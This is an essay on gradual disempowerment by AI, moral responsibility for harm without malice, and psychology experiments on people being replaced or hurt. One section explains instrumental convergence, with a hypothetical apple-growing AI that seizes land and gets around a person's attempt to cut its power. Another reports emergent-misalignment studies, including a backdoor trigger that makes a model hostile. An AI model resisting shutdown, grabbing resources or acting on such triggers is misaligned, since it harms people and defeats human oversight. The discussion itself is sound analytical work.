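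Individuals, as well as companies, are handing over decisions to AI. *Who's in Charge? (2026)* examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It uses an automated, privacy-preserving analysis to find conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't their own, or acting against their own values. It estimates that roughly one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, which would amount to about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About one in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user, which the paper treats as a risk factor for disempowerment rather than a form of it. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried very little risk.

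These figures mostly describe what a conversation could lead to, and signs of actual disempowerment were less common. The sample covers only one company's product, and one week of data isn't enough to identify a trend. We also can't tell from it what people would have done without the chatbot. A woman who lets a chatbot decide whether she should leave her husband has given up her own decision, but she might otherwise have let her sister decide. She can also still ignore the chatbot's answer, unlike the people in the machine-run society.

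## Malice, indifference and harm with no author

People who lost their role through gradual disempowerment might have nobody to blame. To see what difference that makes, suppose a beekeeper loses all forty of her hives in one week in May, and most of a year's income with them. Perhaps a neighbor who has hated her since a lawsuit over a fence poisoned the hives because he wanted her to suffer. Or perhaps the owner of the orchard next door sprayed his trees at noon, when bees are out on the blossom. He knew this would kill them, but a crew to spray after dark would have cost him another $900.

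Or perhaps nobody nearby did anything unusual. Thirty-one farms within range of her bees sow seed coated with a legal insecticide, and each farm leaves too little in the pollen to hurt a bee. Suppose each adds 4 units to what a colony takes in, and 100 units kill it. Together the farms add 124. If one farmer gave up the coating, the total would fall to 120 and the bees would still die. Seven would have to give it up for the bees to survive, which would bring the total down to 96. The farmers also have little choice, because the only seed dealer in the district stocks nothing else. The dealer does so because the farmers' insurer prefers coated seed, and the ministry approved it after testing one field at a time.

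The beekeeper loses forty hives whether the cause is a neighbor, an orchard owner or thirty-one farms, but the cause changes what she can blame them for and how she can protect her next hives.

### Resentment

In *Freedom and Resentment*, the English philosopher Peter Strawson (1963) imagines someone treading on his hand. It may hurt just as much if the person does it by accident while trying to help as if he does it out of contempt or a wish to injure, but Strawson would resent only the contempt or the ill will. He thinks people care a great deal about others' attitudes toward them, demand a certain amount of goodwill or regard, and feel resentment when they don't get it.

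Strawson therefore groups disregard with malevolence. The beekeeper can resent the orchard owner as well as the neighbor, because the owner knew what noon spraying would do to her and decided that it mattered less than $900. She will probably resent the neighbor more, but the fact that the orchard owner had nothing against her doesn't excuse him.

Strawson sorts excuses by how they change the injured person's attitude. If a man didn't know what he was doing, or had no alternative, we still treat him as a responsible adult but accept that this particular injury expressed no ill will. All thirty-one farmers can offer an excuse of this kind. If someone is a small child or severely deranged, we tend to give up resentment altogether and take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which we see him as something to manage, treat or avoid. We can fight or negotiate with such a person, but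 we can't quarrel or reason with him. Most people naturally take this attitude toward a hailstorm, and many take it toward machines.

Strawson also points out that sometimes the injury consists mostly of the attitude, as with an insult or "studied indifference". So the neighbor's version may involve an extra injury, because the beekeeper has an enemy in addition to losing forty hives. If she never finds out, this is like the undiscovered betrayal, and philosophers will disagree about it in the same way.

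But studied indifference requires attention. A man has to notice the beekeeper at the market before he can snub her, so the machine Bratton describes, which doesn't see people, can't be indifferent in this way.

### Bad luck, or somebody's business

The farmers will probably call the beekeeper's loss a misfortune. The political theorist Judith Shklar distrusted such answers. In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), she argued that no fixed rule separates misfortune from injustice, because victims and onlookers see the same event differently. According to *Summer Reading*, a City Ethics post about the book, she held that people who cause suffering have blind spots that make them see it as unavoidable when they are responsible for it or for failing to prevent it.

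Shklar used the term passive injustice for failing to prevent or limit harm when one could have. Nobody causes an earthquake, but a town whose officials ignored the building code has also suffered an injustice. Similarly, if beekeepers had written to the ministry for six years and nobody there had ever tested the combined dose, the beekeeper would have a complaint against the ministry even though nobody had poisoned her bees. But victims can be mistaken too, and if mites killed the colonies, she would be wrong to blame the seed, however sure she felt. Shklar's account gives victims a good claim to a hearing, but establishing what killed the bees still requires testing the pollen.

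In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) asks what the people who take part in such a harm owe to its victims. In her example from the clothing industry, the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, who dealt with an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who used many small factories, which gave work to people in their homes. The company had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. When a factory in this industry closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere. A factory manager who has workers beaten commits a crime, but one who pays very little may truthfully say that he is barely solvent and that a competitor would undercut him if he paid more.

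In Young's account, structural injustice exists when institutions and ordinary conduct together put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power over them or abundant resources. The people involved are mostly pursuing their own goals and following accepted rules.

Responsibility is usually assigned under what Young calls the liability model, which holds people responsible for harms they caused voluntarily and knowingly. This model separates the guilty from everyone else and treats the harm as a departure from an acceptable norm. Young wants to keep it for thugs and negligent officials, but she adds a social connection model for structural injustice. Under this second model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change them, whether or not they are to blame. This responsibility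 is mainly about the future, because the harm will go on until someone intervenes, and it involves questioning conditions that people had accepted as normal.

A single beekeeper's bad year wouldn't meet Young's definition. Her case would come closer if small beekeepers across the region were going out of business while the seed companies did well. The farmers would then owe her and the others some effort to change things, though they would not owe her damages. They could begin by finding seven people willing to use plain seed and pressing the dealer to stock it.

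But people easily neglect a responsibility they share with thirty others. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected, in her foreword to Young's last book, that if someone has a duty to act and does nothing for years, we should be able to blame him for those years. This seems right. A farmer who throws away the beekeeper's tenth letter knows about the problem, and by then he resembles the orchard owner. Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, agrees with Young that structural injustice calls for a new idea of responsibility, but rejects several of the assumptions behind her distinction.

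### Nobody to ask

Suppose the beekeeper tries to complain. The farmers refer her to the dealer, who refers her to the insurer, who says that the ministry approved the seed. At the ministry, a polite official explains that he only applies the test, which a committee designed. In *Reflections on Violence*, Hannah Arendt (1969) described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", an intricate system of offices in which no person or group can be held responsible. She argued that if tyranny is government that doesn't have to answer for what it does, bureaucracy is the most tyrannical kind, because there is nobody left to ask for an answer.

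Arendt thought that bureaucracy made violence more attractive, because people in a full bureaucracy have nobody to argue with, bring a grievance to or put pressure on. She called this "a tyranny without a tyrant". She believed that the student rebellions of the 1960s were everywhere directed against bureaucracy, though students in the East were demanding freedom of speech and thought, which students in the West dismissed as irrelevant.

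Arendt's ranking of tyrannies is open to doubt. A dictator with a grudge might send someone to the beekeeper's house at night, which the ministry won't do. The beekeeper can also vote for a government that will change the test. But Arendt's description would fit quite well with a society that had lost control through gradual disempowerment, especially if a change of government no longer made much difference.

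### Machines that learn

Now suppose the orchard owner buys a sprayer that learns from its results. Over two seasons it tries different hours and finds that spraying at noon leaves the fewest pests. Nobody programmed it to account for bees. The owner didn't choose noon, and the manufacturer couldn't have known that this sprayer would settle on it in this orchard.

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can justly be held responsible for harm caused by a learning machine. Responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine gives the operator control by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. The operator is responsible as long as the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A learning machine changes its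 own rules while it is in use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behavior. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody can be held responsible for the harm they cause.

In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in a tall building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves costly. In another, a robot pet that has learned to gallop to save battery power runs into a child. Some of these systems learn by trial and error while in use, so Matthias regards their mistakes as a necessary part of learning and not merely a product flaw.

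The orchard owner knew that bees fly by day and that the sprayer experimented with the time, even though nobody could have predicted which hour it would choose. He could still have taken precautions, just as a dog owner can shut the gate without knowing which visitor his dog will bite. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without advertising its dangers. He calls this a different point, but it might matter most to the executive on the 34th floor.

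Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. He takes a case from Bernard Williams in which a truck driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would be appalled if the driver shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver must answer to the parents by explaining what happened, assuring them that he took care and perhaps apologizing. On this account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything they should have. After a crash involving a self-driving vehicle, the engineers, the testers, the people who checked that it met the regulations and the person using it could all be answerable, and the difficulty is dealing with so many people.

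Kiener admits that his argument isn't decisive, and the philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the truck driver is answerable. Kiener also uses "responsible" in the weaker sense of owing an explanation, whereas Matthias is concerned with who can justly be held liable or blamed. They could therefore both be right about the sprayer, and the beekeeper might receive six sincere explanations without having anyone to blame.

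Kiener's account is harder to apply to the farms. The bees would have died whatever any one farmer did, so it isn't clear that he caused the deaths. It also isn't clear that he was obliged to guard against a danger the ministry had ruled out.

How much a gap matters depends partly on how much resentment matters. *Responsibility gaps and technology* lists the importance of attitudes like those Strawson described among the main open questions in this debate. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome. A hospital might want to spare a doctor the guilt of deciding which of two patients gets the last bed. But the orchard owner faced no tragic choice, because he could have had both his apples and her bees for $900.

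### Protecting the next forty hives

The law can deter the orchard owner fairly easily because he decides by comparing costs. If the county catches one noon spraying in ten, a fine above $9,000 makes spraying at noon cost more on average than hiring the night crew. We can't calculate a penalty that would deter the neighbor, because he may fear prison but may also hate her enough to risk it. Fining one of the thirty-one farmers would save no bees, but banning the coating would stop all thirty-one at once.

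Bargaining also works best with the orchard owner. The beekeeper can offer him $1,000 to spray after dark, which leaves him $100 better off and saves her far more than $1,000. Agreeing on terms with the neighbor is harder because he wants her to be worse off, so whatever she gains from a deal makes it worse for him. With the farmers, she would have to persuade at least seven, and each would rather seven others went to the trouble.

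On the other hand, she may be able to appease the neighbor. His hatred is about her and the fence, so an apology or a strip of land might end it. The orchard owner has no grievance for her to settle, so he would still spray at noon however agreeable she was.

If the beekeeper moves her hives five miles away, the orchard owner's spray won't reach them, but the neighbor might follow. If she locks the gate, he will climb over it, and if she puts up a camera, he will wear a mask. This is the main reason to fear malice more than indifference. Its target can't rely on ordinary precautions, because someone is working to defeat them. The farmers don't follow her or study her defenses, but she can't easily escape the harm by moving, because farmers five miles away sow the same seed.

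Malice is limited because one person can hate only so many people, and anyone who wants to hurt thousands usually needs helpers, who may refuse. Arendt thought that only robot soldiers could free a ruler from this need. Indifference can harm a million strangers as easily as one, because nobody has to choose the victims.

The neighbor may stop once the beekeeper is ruined, but if he enjoys her suffering, he has a reason to keep her alive and miserable. An indifferent person would have no such reason. The orchard owner stops when the pests are dead and starts again next spring. The farms have no common aim that, once achieved, would let them stop.

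Forty new hives cost the same whoever killed the old ones. When nobody is at fault, a public fund can pay, and Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways of spreading such costs. The meaning of an apology, however, depends on who gives it. According to Strawson, asking for forgiveness involves both admitting that one's attitude deserved resentment and renouncing that attitude. The neighbor could do that, and so could the orchard owner, who might admit that he had treated the beekeeper's living as if it counted for nothing. The farmers have no such attitude to renounce, though they could say that they had played a part and were sorry about the bees. A chatbot attached to the sprayer could produce a well-worded apology, but a setting that kept the sprayer off until dark would help the beekeeper more.

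### Destruction without hatred

The practical comparison between malice and indifference changes if the indifferent party is a very capable machine. In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that an AI might neither hate people nor love them, but could still use their atoms for something else.

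Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) uses two theses to explain how a machine could harm people without malice. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine wouldn't come to care about people just by becoming more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their abilities and acquiring resources. People use land and energy that a machine could put to other purposes, and they might try to switch it off. A powerful enough machine that gave people no weight could therefore have a reason to dispossess or kill them.

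Suppose the orchard's new manager is a machine like the paperclip maximizer, except that it produces apples. After the orchard, it seeks to expand into the beekeeper's field, and then onto the ground under her house. If she tries to cut its power, she becomes an obstacle, and the machine has a reason to find her, predict what she will do and get around her defenses, much as the neighbor did. She has then lost the usual advantage of being a victim of indifference, which is that nobody is after you. She also can't appease the machine, because it has no grievance against her that she could settle.

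She would still be better off in some respects than if the machine hated her. It would pursue her only as far as that helped with the apples, and it would have no reason to make her suffer. It might also bargain with her if she had something useful to it that was easier to trade for than to take. Bargaining protects people only while they have some strength, which is one more reason to worry about losing it gradually.

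The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. A machine with resources to spare might leave people a great deal even if it gave them only a little weight. A machine might also have a modest goal, such as booking a hotel room, and so have little to gain from seizing a power station. Today's chatbots learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, so it is far from obvious that they pursue any single quantity without limit. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give strong grounds for thinking that a catastrophe doesn't require hatred, but how likely one is depends on what goals machines acquire and how much power people give them.

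### Could a machine be malicious?

To be malicious, a machine would have to harm people for the sake of harming them. Some experiments seem at first to have produced such a machine. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't warn the user. None of the examples mentioned hostility toward people. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

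On a selected set of questions, the retrained model gave what the researchers classed as misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving users dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set that the researchers had chosen in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%. They named the effect emergent misalignment because training on a narrow task had changed the model's behavior far outside that task.

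In one control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. That model showed almost no misalignment, so writing insecure code wasn't enough to cause the effect. It seems to have mattered that the original examples showed an assistant deceiving someone who trusted it. In another experiment, the insecure code appeared only after a trigger phrase, and the resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present but hardly ever otherwise.

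In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity in such models that they associated with a "toxic persona". The same pattern appeared when a model processed passages about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Further training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore a misaligned model's ordinary behavior.

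Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that a model with emergent misalignment may answer one question badly and another quite well. They could partly predict the bad answers from the model's internal responses to the questions before the narrow training. They also found that the training shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training examples and on the unrelated questions. This suggests that the training extended an existing tendency to new contexts more than it gave the model a new purpose.

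None of this rules out a motive, but hostile text is poor evidence of one. A language model learns to continue text, and its training material includes many villains. If something makes a villain's words more likely, the model will produce them, much as a novelist can write a murderer's letters without sharing his wish to kill. The analogy is imperfect, because the novelist has a life and opinions outside the book, and it is unclear what a model has apart from the characters it can produce. Even so, a wish to hurt people that a trigger phrase can switch on and off isn't much like the neighbor's hatred.

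Better evidence of malice would come from a machine's choices. Researchers could test whether it harmed people when it gained nothing else by doing so, gave up other goals to do so, and found another way when blocked. Answers to isolated questions can't show any of this. Friendly answers don't show goodwill either, since a machine that wanted to hurt people would have a reason to hide it. Some philosophers would deny that a machine without experiences could want anything. Others would call a machine malicious if it had a stable disposition to pursue harm for its own sake, without settling whether it felt anything.

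The beekeeper can't wait for them to agree. If a model writing in a villain's voice also controls the sprayer, it may kill her bees whether or not anything in it hates her. But what the model is like affects the remedy. If a few hundred examples will correct it, engineers can retrain it before spring. If a person trained it to poison hives, they will also have to find that person, because he can train another model.

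## Experiments on being outdone or replaced by machines

Turing predicted that people would feel humbled if machines came to outthink them. Psychologists have since tried to measure that reaction and identify its causes. Most of their experiments predate capable chatbots. Participants looked at photographs of robots, watched videos that exaggerated what robots could do, or imagined losing a job to one.

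If distress at machines comes from ego injury, losing to a machine should hurt more than losing to a person. A salesman replaced by software can't console himself that the best salesman is still a human being, as he could if a better salesman had replaced him.

### Replaced by a robot or by a person

Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found the opposite. The Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) describes their 11 scenario studies and surveys of over 2,000 people from Europe and North America. In several experiments, participants read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new people or robots. As Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) explains, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to judge the situation from outside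 and others to imagine they were about to lose their own jobs.

*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of participants considering other people's jobs preferred that people take them over, compared with 40% of those who imagined losing their own job. Granulo and his colleagues then measured how sad, angry or frustrated participants felt. Replacement by robots upset them more than replacement by people when others' jobs were at stake, but less when their own were. The researchers also found these effects in people who had recently become unemployed.

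Their explanation is that people judge their own worth mostly by comparing themselves with other people. A bookkeeper who loses her job to another bookkeeper may wonder what the other has that she lacks. If software takes the job, she has less reason to take it personally. Participants did rate robots as less threatening to their identity than human replacements. They also felt less threatened by a human replacement who relied on AI, perhaps because they could attribute some of the rival's advantage to the tool.

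The same people considered robots the greater long-term danger to their place in the workforce. This makes sense, because a bookkeeper replaced by a person can apply for another job, but software may take that job too. But Boston University reports that the threat to self-worth was consistently stronger than these economic worries.

These results are evidence against the simple view that being outdone by a machine injures people's egos. The participants were out of work in either case, but they minded less when they had lost out to a machine than to another person. Falling behind other people seems to be what hurts people's pride.

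However, Granulo and his colleagues measured personal self-worth, whereas Freud was writing about humanity's love of itself. The bookkeeper might feel no worse about her own abilities and still think that humanity had lost status. The robots in the scenario also took only some jobs at one firm and did not surpass people at everything.

When one person replaces another, somebody still earns the wage. That would explain the outsiders' preference for human replacements more simply than species loyalty does.

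Fuchs concludes that people who lose jobs to robots need new skills more than they need help with their self-esteem. He also thinks it "conceivable" that employee representatives will resist automation less than they resist outsourcing. If he is right, the mildness of the hurt is a danger, because workers who don't feel insulted may resist less while they lose their role, and may have less power to respond by the time the economic losses are plain.

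### Robots that could pass for people

The porter can accept being outdone by the forklift partly because it is nothing like him. Social psychologists have found that people want their group to be clearly different from other groups and become uneasy when the difference blurs. They call this a threat to distinctiveness. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) tested whether robots pose this threat to humans as a group.

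In the first study, 182 Italians each looked at photographs of one robot, which was either a plainly mechanical one (such as a four-legged machine used at the Fukushima nuclear plant), a humanoid with a roughly human shape, or an android built to look exactly like a person. They then rated four statements from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral: that the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence, that it could damage relations between people, that someone could easily use it for evil, and that it would soon control humans.

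The average rating was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The gap between mechanical robots and androids is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for this kind of experiment. But even people who saw an android disagreed with the statements on average. Participants also credited androids with more of a mind, but only the androids' human appearance explained the difference in the ratings.

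In a second study, 51 psychology students, all but two of them women, rated all three kinds of robot. This time the perceived damage rose from 2.78 for mechanical robots to 3.08 for humanoids and 4.16 for androids. The students also rated how much each kind blurred the boundary between people and machines, and those ratings rose from 1.73 to 2.72 to 4.47. The blurring seemed to account for part of the perceived damage.

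Before seeing the robots, the students had answered a questionnaire about their regard for humanity. If wounded pride explained the results, we might expect the students who thought most highly of humanity to mind androids most. Their regard for humanity made no difference, but with only 51 students, this is at most a hint that wounded pride was not the cause.

The androids in the photographs didn't outdo anyone, so the participants weren't reacting to humans losing first rank. Ferrari and colleagues compare androids to impostors, such as self-declared vegetarians who eat meat, whom real vegetarians tend to treat harshly. They also acknowledge that their four statements mix several fears. A robot that will soon control humans threatens much more than their identity. Androids may also seem worse in photographs than in person. Ferrari and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 24 people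 interacted with an android, and 45 of the 70 comments recorded included something positive.

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, measured the fears separately and also tested the effect of telling people that robots were superior. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video in which a robot was interviewed about its abilities. Half the videos featured an android copy of its own engineer, and the other half featured NAO, a humanoid that looks clearly mechanical. Following the researchers' script, the robot and the narrator said either that the new robots could outperform people at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, or only that they could do these things.

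Participants then rated how far robots in general threatened human identity and uniqueness, and how far they threatened jobs, safety and resources. These are the averages on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Robot in the video | Threat to identity | Threat to jobs, safety and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms people | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| Android, no comparison with people | 3.87 | 4.33 |
| Humanoid that outperforms people | 3.65 | 4.25 |
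| Humanoid, no comparison with people | 3.74 | 4.49 |

The claim that the robot could outperform people raised both kinds of threat when the robot looked like a man, but made no significant difference to either when the robot was NAO. This interaction between appearance and ability accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

The researchers had expected superior ability to matter by itself, but it didn't. This is the closest these older experiments come to isolating the effect of rank, and it gives little support to the idea that people mind being second in itself. But viewers who heard only that robots played chess may have assumed that the robots would win, in which case both groups believed much the same thing.

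People who saw a threat to identity also tended to see one to jobs and safety (the correlation was 0.65), so it is hard to know how much of the perceived threat to identity would remain if people felt their jobs and safety were secure. It is also uncertain whether the identity scale measures distress. One of its statements was that advances in robotics are challenging "the very essence of what it means to be human," and Bratton would probably agree with that and be happy about it.

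In a later experiment, reported in *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), American participants watched videos of robots that supposedly either could disregard human commands or could only follow them. Seeing robots that could disregard commands made people feel a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity. It also made them more opposed to robotics research. The practical fears often explained more of this opposition than the fears about identity did.

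A robot that ignores orders threatens people's control even if it isn't better than them at anything. Together with the weak effect of superior ability in the earlier experiment, this suggests that people care more about being the ones who decide than about being the best. But the two experiments used different videos, so comparing them directly gives only tentative evidence.

### Changing what counts as human

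People can also respond to a clever machine by changing their minds about what matters. In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) found that an AI's victory over a human champion at the board game Go threatened people's view of humanity as rational and refined.

In three further studies, participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more likely than a control group to regard traits such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or to rate humans above machines on them. In a fourth study, the more people felt that humans had lost their distinctiveness in the threatened traits, the more they valued the other traits as part of being human. Psychologists call this social creativity.

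Santoro and Monin reported a similar shift in 2023 and named it the AI Effect. In their main test, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read either an article about the AI revolution or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of 20 traits was to being human. People who had read about AI rated the traits that seemed distinctively human, such as personality, morality and relationships, higher than people who had read about trees did.

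These people may have been repairing a loss, since otherwise they would have had nothing to compensate for. The fourth study by Cha and colleagues fits that reading quite well.

But people could give the same answers without feeling any loss. A birdwatcher who identifies a species by its red cap will look at the wings instead once she learns that another species has a red cap too. Similarly, if "essential to being human" means "what sets humans apart," then people who learn that machines can use logic have a good reason, other than consoling themselves, to give logic less importance and morality more. The article may also have reminded them of something they already believed. Most parents would rather have a kind child than one who is good at arithmetic, as they did before computers existed.

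To tell these explanations apart, researchers could check whether the people who were most upset changed their ratings most, and whether they felt better afterwards. People who were reasoning like the birdwatcher would have no distress to relieve.

Santoro and Monin's participants also don't seem to have thought that AI had surpassed humans. When asked about abilities, respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 traits, though the gap was small on the traits that AI seemed to share. We therefore can't infer from their answers how people would respond if they believed that machines had overtaken them.

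If people really were repairing a loss, the ease of the repair may not show how large the loss was. It took them only a few minutes with a questionnaire, which might suggest that the loss was small. But the fox in Aesop's fable still has no grapes after he quickly recovers by deciding that they were sour.

The repair may also be temporary. Turing noticed that speakers comforted their audiences by saying that no machine could imitate some human trait, but this comfort ends when a machine does imitate it. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will keep finding new ways to distinguish themselves from AI or will get used to its advances and stop feeling the need to.

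### Comparisons with generative AI

Chatbots make it harder to claim that feelings set humans apart, because they can write a sympathetic letter whether or not they feel any sympathy. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, pilyoung, a developmental psychologist, summarizes research in which people who encountered ChatGPT afterwards questioned the human mind's capacity to feel, as well as whether its abilities were unique. That is not what we would expect if people conceded reason to machines and held on to emotion. She also worries that children who see a chatbot solve hard problems effortlessly may ask why they should bother to learn, but this is not a research finding.

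In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) showed people creative work and led some to believe that generative AI had made it and others that a human peer had. Those who thought AI had made it were more confident in their own ability to do the same task.

Granulo and his colleagues also found, in their work on jobs, that a human rival did more damage to people's view of themselves than a machine did. They explained this by suggesting that people compare themselves less with machines, whereas Reich and Teeny argue that people have started to compare themselves with AI. Perhaps the comparison is flattering because people think AI isn't very creative.

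People who feel confident because they look down on the machine's poems may lose that confidence as AI improves and the poems get better. Those who don't regard the machine as a competitor may stay confident, just as runners can be proud of their times even though a car is faster.

A person can also suffer from comparisons that other people make. *AI-induced dehumanization* proposes that people who see a humanlike mind in a machine may lower their view of humans toward their view of the machine. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes one of the experiments, in which some participants saw robots behave emotionally, for example by dancing. Those participants were then more likely to support replacing workers' meals with shakes or housing workers in capsule dormitories. In another experiment, people who had encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to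 avoid companies known for mistreating their employees.

When the robots had extreme abilities unlike any human's, the effect reversed and participants saw people as *more* human. Only the machines that resembled people harmed human standing, which is roughly the pattern in the older experiments with androids.

The experiments measured attitudes and did not move anyone into a dormitory. But if a manager acted on such attitudes, a worker who had never seen a dancing robot or felt outdone by one could end up worse off. Her complaint would be about the food and the bed, which makes this an instrumental harm, although it begins with a change in how people see human beings.

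### Distress as a sign of loss

An objector to the all-else-equal test might say that people's grief is a sign of a real loss. If so, what triggers the grief should help show what was lost. In these experiments, people reacted to human rivals, threats to jobs and safety, robots that might not obey, and robots that could pass for human. Superior ability alone had little effect. The distress is therefore poor evidence that losing first rank is bad in itself.

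These results do not show that losing rank is harmless. Many participants answered within minutes of seeing a photograph or a video, and most of the machines were weak or imaginary. People who feel nothing when they first read about a machine may come to resent it after living with it for a year.

For many tasks, researchers no longer need to make up a machine that outperforms people. They could have people lose to an AI or to another person at writing or programming, with the same pay either way, and question them again months later to see whether any distress had faded. If they also varied whether participants kept their jobs and their say over the work, they could find out how much of the distress came from each loss.

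Even a perfect experiment of this kind would leave part of the question open. If everyone with a secure income and full control over their work reported no distress, someone who thinks an undiscovered betrayal harms its victim could still believe that losing human centrality had harmed them.

A survey could be more useful to a desire theorist. Researchers could describe the imagined society from the all-else-equal test, make sure participants accepted it as described, and ask whether they would still want humans to be first. The answers would give some idea of how many people want first rank for its own sake, though they wouldn't show whether it is worth wanting.

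## Experiments on intended harm and on being ignored

The beekeeper loses the same hives whoever killed them, but how much an injury hurts a person could depend on what she thinks caused it. Many people would say that having a toe stepped on hurts more when someone did it on purpose.

### Shocks from a partner

In *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, Gray and Wegner (2008) tested this with electric shocks to the wrist, set beforehand at a level each participant found very uncomfortable. Each of the 43 participants met a partner who was secretly working for the researchers, then went alone to another room. The partner sometimes had to choose whether the participant would compare musical tones or receive a shock and rate it. In the intentional group, the partner chose the shock. In the unintentional group, the partner chose the tones, but the participant got the shock because the researchers had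 reversed the choices. Participants in this group knew about the reversal and knew that the partner did not.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the intended shocks 3.62 on average and the unintended ones 3.00, though the two groups had not differed in a practice session. Ratings in the unintentional group fell during the experiment, as usually happens when people get used to repeated pain, but ratings in the intentional group did not. The difference of about 0.7 standard deviations is sizable, but 43 people are too few to measure it precisely.

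These results don't establish that malice made the shocks hurt more. The partner in the unintentional group had picked the harmless task, so those participants knew someone had tried to spare them. Perhaps that goodwill eased their pain and the ill will in the other group added nothing. To find out, researchers need to include shocks that nobody chose.

*Social redistribution of pain and money* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2015) compared pain set by another person's choice with pain set by chance. Two players split 24 shocks, with the split either chosen by one player or set at random by a computer. The 25 players who did not choose rated their pain on a ten-point scale. They rated 6 shocks 0.65 points less painful when the other player had chosen to take the remaining 18 than when chance had set the split. Their ratings for 18 shocks were almost the same whether the other player or chance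 had set the split.

Kindness reduced the pain, but selfishness did not increase it. The researchers suspect that 18 shocks already hurt so much that the ratings had little room to rise. The selfish player was only trying to avoid shocks, which is indifference, not malice. The result is therefore weak evidence, from a small sample, that being hurt by an indifferent person is no more painful than being hurt by bad luck.

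Gray later studied kindness in *The Power of Good Intentions*. Medical Xpress (2012) describes an experiment in which three groups got identical shocks from a partner. According to Story and colleagues, participants who believed their partner was shocking them to earn them more money found the shocks less severe than those whose partner had no apparent motive.

Karos, Meulders and colleagues, in *Hide your Pain*, tried to make the contrast between partners as strong as possible. Each of 32 women received ten shocks from each of two supposed fellow participants. The harsh partner could give between 1 and 10 shocks and chose 10, while the lenient partner could give between 10 and 20 and also chose 10. The women rated the pain of the harsh partner's shocks 6.18 out of 10, compared with 5.71 for the lenient partner's. When told the roles would be reversed, they assigned an average of 8.45 shocks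 to the harsh partner and 3.84 to the lenient one. Nine assigned the harsh partner more than the ten she had given them.

But the lenient partner also expressed concern for the participant, while the harsh one acted distant, and the same woman always played each part. The participants may have reacted more to the partner's manner than to her choice. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the comparison partner was not especially kind and had been told to give ten shocks. Participants in that experiment did not rate the deliberate shocks as more painful.

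*Feeling More Pain, Yet Showing Less* describes an experiment in which 67 people each received five shocks, believing that five was the minimum, a fixed number or the maximum. Karos and colleagues report that deliberate shocks hurt more in that experiment only for people who tend to dwell on pain and expect the worst. They looked for the same pattern in their own data and did not find it. Together, the experiments give fair evidence that pain from a hostile person feels worse than pain from a kind one. It is much less certain that pain from a hostile person feels worse than pain from someone who had no choice.

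Participants may also have raised their pain ratings to reproach the partner. This was possible in *Hide your Pain*, where the women gave their ratings aloud with the partner sitting across the table. But their faces showed less pain with the harsh partner, perhaps because people hide weakness from someone hostile. Reproach is less likely in Gray and Wegner's experiment, where the partner was in another room.

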